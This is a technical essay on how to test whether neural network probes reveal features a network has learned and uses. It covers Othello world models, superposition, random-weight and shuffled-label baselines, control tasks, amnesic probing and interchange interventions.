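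Voita and Titov measured code length, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels given the representations, and found differences that accuracy mostly did not show. They compared ELMo, an early language model, with a version whose layers above the word vectors had random weights. For parts of speech, nonlinear probes on the first layer scored 97.8 per cent on the trained model and 95.7 per cent on the random one, but the code for the random model was 53 per cent longer. They also gave each word a random tag. A probe on the word vectors was more accurate on these tags than on the real parts of speech, at 96.3 per cent against 93.7, but the code for the random tags was longer, at 302 kilobits against 173.

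Code length still depends on how the probe learns and on the number of labels sent. As the dataset grows, the extra bits needed while the probe learns are spread over more labels, and the average code length per label approaches the final cross-entropy. With enough data and a flexible enough probe, the measure therefore moves back towards mutual information. A comparison of two networks should use the same labels and the same amount of data.

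### The Othello board

The best-known case of a feature that looked nonlinear comes from the board game Othello. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an 8-layer transformer on 20 million random but legal games. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it encloses. The network's only input was the list of squares played. Training reduced its error rate in predicting legal next moves from 93 per cent to 0.01 per cent.

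Li and colleagues then probed for whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20 per cent of the time on the trained network and about 27 per cent of the time on an untrained one. Probes with one hidden layer had an error rate as low as 1.7 per cent on the trained network but about 25 per cent on the untrained one, so the probes alone could not account for the low error. They concluded that the trained network had a nonlinear representation of the board.

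*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) studied the same network but labelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), rather than as black or white. Linear probes for these labels reached 99.6 per cent accuracy, slightly better than the nonlinear probes for black and white.

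The two sets of labels are related by an XOR, since a disc is black if it is "mine" on black's turn or "yours" on white's turn. Because the turn alternates with every move, a disc's owner alone gives almost no information about its colour. This also explains the odd scores of the original linear probes. About 53 per cent of the squares in Li and colleagues' data were empty, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of the rest would be right about 76 per cent of the time. The best linear probes for colour scored about 80 per cent in the original paper and 75 per cent in Nanda and colleagues' table.

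In Othello, the network had computed which squares belonged to the player about to move and which to the opponent. The nonlinear probe combined that with whose turn it was to get the colour of each piece. The rules are the same for both players, so the network has no obvious need to represent absolute colour.

Nanda and colleagues caution that whether a representation counts as linear depends on what the researcher takes the feature to be. They imagine a neuron in a physics model whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron represents distance nonlinearly, but it is a linear representation of squared distance, which is the quantity used in Newton's law of gravity. They also found that linear probes could identify the discs that had just been flipped, a feature the earlier study had not looked for.

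Later work has mostly supported the view that the network represents the board linearly. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) got good results with linear probes even on a one-layer Othello network. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) repeated the test on a wider range of models, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, and reported more direct evidence that they learn the board. By 2025, research on how the network picks its moves, such as *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, started from the linear view.

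### Circles and magnitudes

Relabelling doesn't always produce a single direction. Engels and colleagues (2024), whose work is one of two rival accounts of feature representation that Garg and colleagues mention, describe features that need more than one dimension. For example, networks represent the days of the week as points on a circle.

If a network represents the seven days of the week as evenly spaced points on a circle, a linear probe can separate Tuesday from the other six days, or the weekend from the working week. It can't separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the rest, because a straight line cuts a circle in at most two places and these days alternate with others. A probe that fails to detect the days when a Monday, Wednesday and Friday class meets is therefore poor evidence that the network doesn't represent the day of the week. A probe for the cosine and sine of the day's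 angle, like the one for addition modulo 100, would find it.

The features in the other account, by Csordás and colleagues (2024), are harder to make readable by a linear probe through relabelling. The account covers recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and update a single hidden state. Some of these networks encode an item's position in the size of its vector instead of its direction. A simplified example is storing the digits 4, 7 and 3 as the single number 0.473. If all digits are equally likely, a linear probe on that number has an $R^2$ of 0.99 for the first digit, 0.01 for the second and 0.0001 for the third. A nonlinear reader can recover all three by reading the first digit, removing it, multiplying the rest by ten and repeating.

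### Storing more features than dimensions

A linear probe can also miss features that the network stores as directions, if there are too many of them. In superposition, a network stores more features than its hidden state has coordinates by using directions that are nearly perpendicular. This works best when only a few features are active at once, which seems likely for language because any one sentence covers very few of the possible topics.

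Suppose there are $m$ features, of which at most $k$ are active (not zero) for any input, and feature $j$ has value $z_j$ between −1 and 1. The network stores each one along its own direction $a_j$, so the hidden state is

$$h = \sum_{j=1}^{m} z_j a_j$$

Garg and colleagues asked how wide the hidden state has to be for a reader to recover every feature. If the reader can be nonlinear, a classical result from a field called compressed sensing gives a sufficient width of order

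$$k\log\frac{m}{k}$$

The reader in that result looks through all the sets of feature values that would produce the hidden state and picks the one whose absolute values have the smallest sum. If the reader has to be linear and each feature's error must stay below a fixed $\epsilon$, Garg and colleagues prove that a width of order $k^2\log m$ is enough, and that a width of at least order

$$\frac{k^2}{\log k}\log\frac{m}{k}$$

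is necessary. In both cases the number of features can grow exponentially with the width, so linear reading is compatible with a great deal of superposition. The difference is in how many features can be active at once.

The reason is interference. A linear probe $b_i$ for feature $i$ returns

$$b_i^\top h = z_i\, b_i^\top a_i + \sum_{j\ne i} z_j\, b_i^\top a_j$$

The first term is the feature itself and the sum is interference from the others. In the worst case, all the interference terms have the same sign, so keeping their total below $\epsilon$ requires each overlap $b_i^\top a_j$ to be smaller than about $\epsilon/k$. Random directions in $d$ dimensions typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt d$. Setting this equal to $\epsilon/k$ gives a width of $k^2/\epsilon^2$, which grows as the square of $k$. Avoiding unusually large overlaps among all $m$ features adds a logarithmic factor.

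Choosing the directions cleverly doesn't help much. The table of overlaps between probes and features has $m$ rows and $m$ columns, but its rank is at most $d$ because the hidden state has only $d$ dimensions. A table with ones on its diagonal and very small numbers elsewhere needs a high rank. Garg and colleagues use this to show that, if $d$ is too small, every large enough group of features contains a pair that interferes strongly. A counting argument then shows that some probe gets strong interference from at least $2k$ features. At least $k$ of these shift the probe's output in the same direction, so an input with only those $k$ features active exceeds the error limit.

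With a million features, doubling the number of active features $k$ from 10 to 20 multiplies the nonlinear expression by about 1.9. For linear reading, it multiplies the sufficient width by 4 and the necessary width by about 2.9.

The linear bound covers every combination of active features, including the worst case. If the overlaps have random signs, they partly cancel, and $k$ of them add up to about $\sqrt k$ times a single overlap. Linear probes may therefore do much better on ordinary inputs than the bound suggests. The nonlinear result applies to a search procedure much more powerful than a typical probe. Garg and colleagues show that adding a constant and an increasing activation function to a single weighted sum doesn't improve on linear reading, but they leave open what a two-layer network could do.

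### Absent or only hard to read

Superposition can make a narrow network look as if it lacks features that it has. Suppose that a network stores 1,000 features as directions, and that the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The $R^2$ values of the best linear probes then add up to at most the width of the hidden state, because together the probes can only recover that many independent combinations of features. The average $R^2$ is therefore at most 0.5 at a width of 500, but can reach 1 at a width of 1,000. If only about ten features are active at a time, a suitable nonlinear probe could probably still recover all 1,000 from the narrower network. The gap of 0.5 would then be due entirely to how accessible the features are to a linear probe.

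$R^2$ can exaggerate that gap. A rarely active feature has low variance, so a little interference lowers its $R^2$ a lot, though a simple threshold might still correctly detect whether the feature is active.

One check is to run the same nonlinear probe on both networks. If the gap remains, the narrow network more likely lacks the feature, though the probe may be too weak to find it. If the gap disappears, the narrow network may have the feature in a less accessible form, or the probe may be computing it from simpler features, as with the XOR. Code lengths help to distinguish these two cases, because a probe that has to learn the task itself will usually need more examples, which lengthens the code. Even if the networks differ only in how accessible the feature is, their performance could differ, because later layers also have to extract the feature.

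This problem comes up in the study by Kantamneni and colleagues of 25 small transformers that had to work out a slope $w$. Their probe used only weighted sums of the hidden state, but it could predict any combination of powers of the slope,

$$a_1 w + a_2 w^2 + \dots + a_n w^n$$

and it chose the combination that was easiest to read. Going beyond the square made no real difference. They classed a network as not encoding the slope if this search failed, as it did for many of the smaller networks, and acknowledged that an MLP might still recover the slope from the hidden states. They thought a transformer was unlikely to use the slope in such a form, but a single MLP layer can use the XOR of two bits that no linear probe can read. Some of the smaller networks could therefore have had the slope in a form that the search did not cover.

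## Separating what the network learned from what the probe learned

A probe can also find a feature that the network never learned. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) probed a network trained to generate molecules that chemists could synthesise. Linear probes recovered properties such as drug-likeness from its hidden states. The study also ran the same probes on a network with the same architecture but random weights, using the same 32,054 molecules. The score for drug-likeness was 0.586 on the trained network and 0.581 on the untrained one. The untrained network scored within 0.036 of the trained one on every property, and slightly higher for molecular size and weight.

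Training had changed the network, because only the trained version could generate good molecules, but the probes did not detect the change. The paper attributes the probes' scores to the architecture and the way the molecules are fed into the network, and it advises against using such probes as evidence of learned chemistry.

There are two main ways a probe can score well on a network that has learned nothing. Information in the input can reach the probe through the network's random layers, or the probe can learn the answers from its own training labels.

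### How much a linear probe can memorise

In 1965, the information theorist Thomas Cover worked out how many ways a flat boundary can split a set of points. Suppose there are $n$ hidden states with $d$ coordinates each, and they are in general position, which in a plane means that no three points are on one line. The number of yes/no labellings that a linear probe can match perfectly is

$$2\sum_{i=0}^{d}\binom{n-1}{i}$$

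Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, proves this by adding one point at a time. A separable labelling of the old points can be extended in two ways if some boundary that produces it also passes through the new point, because a tiny shift of that boundary puts the new point in either class. Otherwise, the labelling can be extended in only one way.

For four points in a plane, the formula gives 14 of the 16 possible labellings. If the points are the corners of a square, the two missing labellings are XOR and its reverse.

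A linear probe can match every two-class labelling of up to $d + 1$ points, and exactly half of the labellings of $2(d + 1)$ points. Huang and colleagues' smallest model has a width of 64, so these limits are 65 and 130 tokens. The comparison task has 100 tokens, and a probe on that model could still match about 99.9 per cent of their two-class labellings.

Matching a complete order is harder. *The Number of Linearly Inducible Orderings of Points in d-Space* (Cover, 1967) describes an art judge who ranks paintings by a weighted average of their attributes. With at least $n - 1$ attributes, the judge can put $n$ paintings in general position in any order by choosing the weights. Similarly, a linear probe can match any order of 100 tokens with 99 coordinates, and all but the smallest of Huang and colleagues' models have at least 192. With 64 coordinates, Cover's formula implies that the probe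 can match fewer than one order in $10^{20}$.

A probe can get a high score without matching the order exactly. A regression without a penalty that uses $d$ coordinates to fit a random order of 100 tokens has an average $R^2$ of $d/99$ on those same tokens, up to a maximum of 1. On untrained networks, this gives 0.65 at a width of 64 and 1 at a width of 192 or more. A researcher who looked only at this score would conclude that larger networks represent the order better, although none had learned it.

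Huang and colleagues fitted their regression to the top 50 principal components of the hidden states, so the probe has the same number of weights at every width. The probe would still reach an average $R^2$ of about 0.51 for a random order on the tokens used for fitting. To show that the network learned the real order, a researcher can fit the probe on some of the tokens and predict the values of the others, or show that the same probe does much worse on shuffled orders. With 99 or more coordinates, only the test on held-out tokens can show this.

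### Shuffled labels

To run this check, the researcher randomly shuffles the labels across examples and repeats the whole procedure. The probe should then score near chance on fresh examples. If it doesn't, there is probably a mistake, such as examples appearing in both the fitting set and the test set.

*Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) probed language models for geographical facts and repeated the shuffle ten times. For continuous features, it reported how much of the average error on shuffled labels the real probe removed:

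$$1 - \frac{\text{error on the real labels}}{\text{error on the shuffled labels}}$$

This measure is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for one that does no better on the real labels than on shuffled ones. Ten shuffles give a rough average but only weak evidence that a small advantage is real. If the labels were unrelated to the hidden states, the score on the real labels would still beat all ten shuffled scores in one study out of 11. Reducing that to one in 100 takes 99 shuffles.

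Each run on shuffled labels should repeat the choice of layer, because the best score among many layers is partly luck. If scores on shuffled labels vary across layers with a standard deviation of 0.02, the best of 32 independent layers would score about 0.04 above chance on average. Layers are not independent, so the inflation is usually smaller. Shuffled runs measure it directly if the researcher compares the best score on real labels with the best score on shuffled labels.

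Ordinary shuffling can't show which link between input and label the probe is using, because it breaks all of them. Mehrafarin and Konstas had this problem with their probes of written reasoning. Copying an early hidden state produced the right answer more often at some positions than at others, so a probe could have done well just by recognising the position.

Mehrafarin and Konstas therefore shuffled labels only among states at the same position, which preserved the link between position and success. All 50 probes at the layers they focused on did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones. The average difference in AUROC was 0.284 for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen, so the probes detected more than position.

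### Random-weight networks

A random-weight baseline, like the one in the molecule study, shows how much of a probe's score comes from information passing through the network. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) measured this in a simulation. It used random cosine functions to convert two numbers into 256 inputs for an untrained network. Once the network was about 100 units wide, a linear probe could recover both numbers almost perfectly.

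A probe can find a feature in an untrained network because each random unit computes a different nonlinear function of the input. With enough units, some weighted sum of them comes close to almost any smooth function. Testing the probe on fresh examples doesn't reveal that the network never learned the feature, because the same weighted sum works on them too. The effect also grows with width, so a comparison of model sizes needs an untrained network of each size.

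Kutluozen and colleagues then tested DINOv3, a vision network trained on images. They generated pictures of four people and two animals and probed for the positions of all six. The average $R^2$ was 0.88 on the trained network and 0.33 on an untrained one. But both probes used the same ridge penalty, and the untrained network's features varied less, so the penalty affected them more. When the researchers chose the penalty by cross-validation, the untrained network scored 0.66, so more than half of the apparent effect of training had come from the penalty. The trained network kept its advantage on the animals, which were small in the pictures.

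They also reversed the probe, predicting the hidden states from the positions. The twelve position coordinates explained 18 per cent of the variance in the trained network's hidden states and 2 per cent in the untrained network's. The reversed probe separated the two networks more clearly than the ordinary probe did, but it isn't always reliable: on two standard sets of test images, the untrained network scored higher on the reversed probe even though the trained one scored higher on the ordinary probe. A feature can also be easy to read and useful to the network while accounting for very little of the variance.

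Untrained language models can score well above chance too. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched for features in three language models and in untrained copies of them. The trained models scored 0.76 to 0.84 and the untrained copies 0.60 to 0.68, where 0.5 is chance. Depending on the model, 36 to 52 per cent of the trained model's margin over chance was therefore present before training. The paper attributes this to the random layers preserving similarities between the input token vectors.

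Random-weight networks are a strong baseline only for features that can be read almost directly from the input, such as which word is present or where a large object is. For features that require more computation, or knowledge that isn't in the input, they may score near chance, which a trained network can easily beat. In the comparison task, an untrained network can't help a probe predict the values of held-out tokens.

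A probe can also do better on a trained network than on an untrained one even if the network hasn't learned the feature, perhaps just because training on ordinary text makes the words easier to identify. A better baseline is a network trained on the same text without the task. Huang and colleagues came close to this with their 1B model by training several versions that differed only in how often the task appeared. The order was easier to read in versions trained on the task more often, which is hard to explain by width or ordinary training.

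### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe can do well even on fresh sentences by memorising a label for each word. Hewitt and Liang (2019) describe a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They probed the language model ELMo for parts of speech, using 45 tags. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can predict these tags only by recognising the word and recalling its tag. Their measure, selectivity, is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

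The table shows their results for two of ELMo's layers and for an untrained layer on top of the same word vectors. The nonlinear probe has one hidden layer of 1,000 units.

| Hidden states | Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained layer | Linear | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | Linear | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
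| Untrained layer | Nonlinear | 97.1 | 95.5 | 1.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | Nonlinear | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, second layer | Nonlinear | 97.0 | 88.2 | 8.8 |

On the first layer, the nonlinear probe was 0.1 points better than the linear one on the real tags but 21.6 points better on the random tags. Its small advantage on the real tags may therefore come from memorising words. On a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, a nonlinear probe scored 93.0 per cent on the random version and 92.3 per cent on the real one.

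Probes were only 0.3 points more accurate on the real tags with the second layer than with the untrained layer, but they were much less accurate on the random tags. Hewitt and Liang infer that the probe on the second layer relied less on word identity and more on something the network had computed. This is plausible, and it would mean that the 0.3-point gain understates what the layer had learned about parts of speech. But selectivity would also rise if a layer lost information about which word it was processing without representing grammar any better.

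Selectivity is often criticised for depending heavily on how the researcher tunes the probe. When Hewitt and Liang reduced the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, accuracy on the real tags fell by only 0.1 points, but selectivity rose from 4.5 to 16.6. Dropout, the most popular way to limit probes at the time, lowered selectivity slightly, to 4.1. A single selectivity figure is therefore weak evidence of what a network has learned. Reporting accuracy on both the real tags and the control task for a range of probe settings is more informative, as is using code length, which increases when the probe has to memorise.

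Comparing model sizes is even harder because a linear probe on a wider network has more weights and can memorise more random tags. Selectivity could therefore fall with width even if the feature were equally easy to read.

A control task gives each word a random tag, which stays the same wherever the word appears. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can learn such a task. It trained a prompt that made the language model itself produce the tags, without a separate classifier. This method got 74.48 per cent of the random tags right, only about 20 points below its accuracy on real tags. The network's hidden states indicate which word is being tagged, so the score on a control task depends on the network as well as the probe.

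A probe can be selective by using surface patterns that many words share, so the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) makes too strong a claim when it treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property". In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) probed 25 language models for inflection, such as the tense of a verb, and checked the probes with control tasks that gave words arbitrary labels. In English, linear probes for inflection were right at least 90 per cent of the time in every layer. But most regular English past tenses end in *-ed*, so a classifier that saw only the last two letters would do much better on real tenses than on arbitrary labels.

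Control tasks work unusually well for the comparison task because its secret order already assigns each token a random value. A researcher can draw new orders in the same way, and the only difference is that the network saw examples of the real order during training. If a probe can predict the values of held-out tokens for the real order but not for new ones, the network probably learned the real order.

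### When the words give the label away

An input-only baseline can show whether a probe's score could be matched without the network. The researcher trains a classifier on the input itself, for example on which words it contains. If this classifier does as well as the probe, the probe's score is not evidence that the network computed anything. The network might still have the feature, but this dataset can't be used to show it.

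In the comparison task, logistic regression on the identities of the two tokens can correctly classify new pairings of tokens it saw in training, without using any hidden states.

*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) found that in many public datasets for detecting harmful text, the label could be predicted from the words alone. On some public safety datasets, a probe on a 7-billion-parameter model nearly reached its maximum score with only 32 labelled examples.

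They therefore built six new datasets from minimal pairs, in which two examples differ only in the words that determine the label. One true statement was "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army", and the false version named the Marine Corps instead. Each wrong answer was true of someone else, so a probe couldn't just learn that certain answers were always false. For harmful requests, one pair differed only in whether the user wanted to print twenty-pound notes or stage money.

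Minimal pairs prevent a probe from using anything the two examples share, such as topic, length or format. The words that differ can still reveal the label if the same ones keep appearing in the harmless example. Wu and Wei tracked such words while generating the data and put them in the other example in later pairs.

The comparison task has natural minimal pairs, because "address analyze" and "analyze address" contain the same tokens but have opposite labels. A probe that only detects which tokens are present will therefore fail, but one that has memorised a value for each token will still succeed.

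### New topics and formats

A probe can pass all these checks and still depend on the topic or format of its training examples. To test for this, Kutluozen and colleagues drew the same scenes in two visual styles, subtracted each style's average hidden state, then fitted a probe on one style and tested it on the other. The correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65 on the trained network and from 0.51 to 0.23 on the untrained one. For the animals, the correlation was still about 0.76 on the trained network, but zero or below on the untrained one.

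The corresponding $R^2$ fell much further, from 0.82 within a style to as low as −58.8 across styles. This was mostly a problem of scale, since a probe can put the positions in roughly the right order while giving numbers that are far too large. Rescaling the probe's output using half the pictures in the new style raised the $R^2$ to 0.16 in one direction and 0.31 in the other, compared with 0.01 and 0.02 on the untrained network. So training had produced something that carried over to the new style, but much less than the original 0.82 suggested.

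If a probe fails on a format it wasn't fitted to, the network may still represent the feature in that format, but along a different direction. This may be why Yuchi and colleagues' number probes did badly on a notation they weren't fitted to.

### The order of the checks

A careful researcher checks the dataset before running the network. An input-only classifier takes little compute to train and can show whether the labels leak. If they do, the researcher needs minimal pairs or better data. The researcher then decides what to hold out, which should be whole tokens, topics or documents if the probe could memorise them.

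The researcher then fits the probe, choosing the layer and penalty without using the test examples, and repeats the whole search with shuffled labels. If the real labels give a clearly better score, the researcher next runs the probe on an untrained network of the same size, choosing the penalty separately for that network. A control task is most useful when the probe is nonlinear or the same words have to appear in both the fitting and test sets. Testing on a new format comes after these checks, since there is little point in testing whether a result transfers before it is supported in the first format.

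Comparing model sizes requires repeating the shuffled-label and random-weight checks at every size, because a wider network can make it easier for the probe to memorise labels and can pass more information through random layers. If the probe's accuracy on the feature is still clearly above both baselines, it is worth running the more demanding test of changing the feature inside the network and checking whether the answer changes.

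## Testing whether the network uses the feature

A network can represent a feature that has no effect on its answer, because the later layers may not respond to the feature's direction. Suppose the feature lies along a direction $a$ in the hidden state, and a neuron in the next layer computes a weighted sum of the hidden state with weights $u$. If $u^\top a = 0$, changing the feature's value doesn't change the neuron's input. A probe can still read the feature because it has its own weights.

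A probe can also succeed by reading something that varies along with the feature. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists this as an open problem, because probes detect correlations in hidden states, not causal variables. To address it, researchers intervene on the network by changing the hidden state partway through a run, letting the remaining layers finish the computation, and checking what happens to the answer.

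### Removing the feature

The simplest intervention erases whatever a linear probe reads. Take a logistic probe with weights $w$ and constant $b$. It is uninformative when its score is zero, because it then gives "yes" a probability of 0.5. The researcher wants the smallest edit $\delta$ that brings this about, to disturb the rest of the hidden state as little as possible. The edit has to satisfy

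$$w^\top(h+\delta)+b = 0, \quad\text{so}\quad w^\top\delta = -(w^\top h+b)$$

The size of a dot product is at most the product of the two vectors' lengths, so the length of $\delta$ must be at least $|w^\top h+b|/\lVert w\rVert$. Only an edit parallel to $w$ can be that short, which gives

$$h' = h - \frac{w^\top h+b}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

Any edit can damage a hidden state and lower the network's accuracy, so the researcher repeats the experiment as a control with a random direction in place of $w$, moving each hidden state by the same distance. A larger drop in accuracy with $w$ than with the random direction is evidence that the network used the feature.

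The edit disables one probe, but it doesn't necessarily remove the feature. In the earlier example of two overlapping features, the hidden state was $(z_1+0.8z_2,\;0.6z_2)$ and the probe for $z_1$ had weights $(1,-4/3)$. The smallest edit turns the hidden state into

$$h' = (0.8z_1+z_2)\,(0.8,\;0.6)$$

The old probe now always returns zero, but if the two features are independent and have equal variance, a new probe fitted to the edited states can still predict $z_1$ with an $R^2$ of 0.39. A second round of removal would erase the remaining information about $z_1$, but it would also erase $z_2$. Subtracting $z_1(1,0)$ would have removed the task feature completely and left the other one intact, though it would have required a larger change to the state.

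Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested which grammatical features the language model BERT needs for predicting words. They fitted a linear probe for a feature, removed the probe's directions, fitted another probe to what remained, and continued until a new probe did hardly better than always guessing the most common label. They then tested how well BERT could predict the word from its edited final hidden state. For comparison, they removed the same number of random directions.

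The word was in BERT's input, so BERT was right 94 per cent of the time without any edit. All figures except the number of directions are percentages.

| Feature | Most common label | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Words right after removal | Words right after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 11.4 | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 13.2 | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
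| Part of speech, 12 tags | 31.8 | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 86.1 | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 59.3 | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 58.5 | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

The probe was about 26 points more accurate than guessing at identifying the start of a phrase, yet removing that feature did not lower BERT's accuracy. Removing the 12 part-of-speech tags lowered it by 32 points. Across the six features, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removal lowered BERT's accuracy, though six is a small sample.

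The first row shows very little, because BERT's hidden state has only 768 coordinates and removing 738 random directions also ruins it. The control is imperfect in the other rows too, because it matches the number of directions removed but not how far the hidden states move, and they may vary more along the probe's directions than along random ones. For the 12 tags, there is also evidence from Elazar and colleagues, who supplied the tags again alongside the edited hidden states and retrained the output layer. Accuracy recovered to 97 per cent, though some of that recovery came from the retraining, which added 3 to 4 points even when nothing had been removed.

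The result for phrases depends on BERT's task. When the researchers masked the word, so that BERT had to predict it from the context, its normal accuracy was 57.7 per cent. Removing information about where phrases end lowered this by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 points for removing random directions. BERT apparently makes slight use of phrase boundaries at its final layer to predict a masked word, but none to repeat an unmasked one.

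If removing a feature doesn't change a network's answer, that is weak evidence that the network doesn't use the feature, because the network may have it in several places. Whether a word ends a phrase is a yes/no feature, but it still took 11 rounds to remove. After one round, the later layers could probably still have read it in other ways. Elazar and colleagues also removed the 12 tags from one of BERT's first seven layers and probed the layers after it. With the word visible, these probes scored only 6 to 13 points below normal, so the later layers had largely restored the feature.

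In the comparison task, even completely removing a token's value from its hidden state might not stop the network from using that value. The hidden state may still indicate which token it is, and a later layer could look up the value again. Attention may also have already copied the value to the second token's position.

### Exchanging one value for another

If a network uses a feature, removing the feature should make its answers worse, but many other kinds of damage would too. An interchange intervention replaces part of one input's hidden state with the same part from another input, which gives the network a different value of the feature. Researchers can then check whether the network gives the particular answer that the new value should produce.

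Suppose the base input in the comparison task is a pair of tokens with values 30 and 50. The right answer is "true" because the first value is smaller. The source input is a pair with values 70 and 90, so the right answer is also "true". The researcher runs the network on the source and stores the part of the first token's hidden state that supposedly represents its value. The researcher then runs the network on the base, replaces the same part of the first token's hidden state with the stored one, and runs the later layers. If the network uses this part as the first token's value, it now compares 70 with 50 and answers "false".

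Neither input gives "false" on its own, so the network can't have produced that answer just by copying its answer to the source.

Exchanging the whole hidden state would show little about whether the network uses the feature. In Huang and colleagues' training data, the first token of the pair opens the text, so its hidden state depends on that token alone. Replacing that entire state at an early layer is nearly the same as replacing the token in the input, and any network that solves the task would give the predicted answer, however it represents the order. The test is informative only if the researcher exchanges the feature's value and leaves the rest of the token's representation unchanged.

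That requires knowing which part of the hidden state to exchange. Distributed alignment search (DAS), a method by Geiger and colleagues, learns it from examples. Let $h_b$ and $h_s$ be the hidden states from the base and the source. DAS rotates both with a matrix $R$, takes the first $k$ coordinates from the source and the others from the base, and rotates the result back:

$$h^* = R^\top\left[\,S R h_s + (I-S) R h_b\,\right]$$

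In this formula $I$ is the identity matrix, and $S$ is a diagonal matrix with $k$ ones followed by zeros. $R$ is orthogonal, so its first $k$ rows can be any $k$ perpendicular directions of length 1. The network's weights stay fixed, and training adjusts $R$ to make the network give the predicted answer $y^*$ after the exchange:

$$\min_R\; -\sum \log p\left(y^* \mid \text{base},\; h_b \leftarrow h^*\right)$$

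With $k=1$, only the first row of $R$ matters. If this row is $v$, the exchange becomes

$$h^* = h_b + \left(v^\top h_s - v^\top h_b\right)v$$

For example, if the network represents a value $n$ as a component of length $0.1n$ along $v$, the base token's component is 3 and the source token's is 7. The exchange adds $4v$ to the base token's hidden state and changes nothing else.

Huang and colleagues trained DAS on 1,000 such pairs of inputs and searched every layer at the positions of the two tokens. In the residual stream of the first layer, they found a one-dimensional subspace for which the network gave the predicted answer 96 per cent of the time. They conclude that the network represents the order of all the tokens along a single direction and uses it to compare them.

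The 96 per cent should be compared with a baseline, because the predicted answer is often the same as the original one. If the source value were 40 instead of 70, the answer would stay "true", and an exchange that did nothing would count as a success. The answer should change only when the base's second value lies between the first values of the base and the source. If the three values are random, this happens a third of the time, so a network that solves the task would score about 67 per cent even if nothing were exchanged. Huang and colleagues do not give this baseline.

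Failures on 4 per cent of all the pairs amount to at most 12 per cent of the pairs where the answer should change. The exchange therefore changed the answer as predicted in at least 88 per cent of these cases. This is strong evidence, though further from perfect than 96 per cent suggests. Huang and colleagues do not state whether they measured success on inputs that DAS had not seen in training, and the evidence would be stronger if they had confirmed that they did.

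They also intervened on one MLP layer at a time in three of their models, and the first layer had the largest effect on the predictions, which fits the DAS result. They report no comparable success rate for modular addition, and they chose Fourier modes because earlier research had found that networks use them for that task. The evidence that their own models use the feature is therefore much stronger for comparison than for addition.

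### Exchanges that work through unused directions

An exchange can change the answer as predicted even if the network doesn't normally use the exchanged part. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a tiny network that copies its input $x$ to its output. Its hidden state is $(x, 0, x)$, and its output is twice the second coordinate plus the third. The first coordinate varies with $x$ but doesn't affect the output, while the second could affect the output but is always 0.

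Suppose that the base input is 3 and the source input is 7, and the researcher exchanges the component along the direction halfway between the first two coordinates. The base hidden state changes from $(3, 0, 3)$ to $(5, 2, 3)$, and the output becomes $2\times 2+3 = 7$. This is the same output the network gives when its input is 7, although the network normally carries its input to the output through the third coordinate, which still contains 3. The output changed because the first coordinate differs between the two inputs, and the exchange added part of that difference to the second coordinate, which affects the output.

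Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in the language model GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences that mention two people. For example, if Mary and John go shopping and John then gives some milk to someone, the right completion is "Mary". They used DAS to look for a direction that represents which name came first, searching separately in the residual stream after layer 8 and in the layer 8 MLP, where earlier work had found no significant contribution to the task. They measured how far each exchange reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction of more than 100 per cent means that, on average, the model came to prefer the wrong name.

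| Exchanged part | Reduction in the MLP (%) | Reduction in the residual stream (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Direction found by DAS | 46.7 | 140.7 |
| Same direction without its disconnected component | 13.5 | 127.5 |
| Whole hidden state at that site | −8 | 123.6 |

The disconnected component of the MLP direction does not affect the layer's output, so removing it should make no difference if the network uses that direction. But removing it eliminated most of the exchange's effect. Exchanging everything in the MLP even made the model slightly more confident in the right name. In the residual stream, the disconnected component is the part that does not affect the three attention heads that mainly use the signal. All three exchanges had similar effects there.

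This illusion can easily arise in MLPs. In GPT-2 Small, the MLP's 3,072 internal values feed into a residual stream of 768 coordinates, so at least three quarters of the internal dimensions have no effect on the output. When Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers, they could still find a direction, one with an even stronger effect on the model's behaviour, so the direction found with DAS was clearly not something the MLP had learned.

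However, whether a direction counts as unused can depend on the choice of coordinates. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating the hidden layer of their tiny network makes the supposedly illusory direction the genuine one. In their real examples, such a rotation would have to mix the MLP with the residual stream, which are separate parts of the network. The criticism is therefore convincing for the MLP but doesn't show that DAS is unreliable in general. Makelov and colleagues consider the residual stream less prone to the illusion, because every update at a token's position passes through it.

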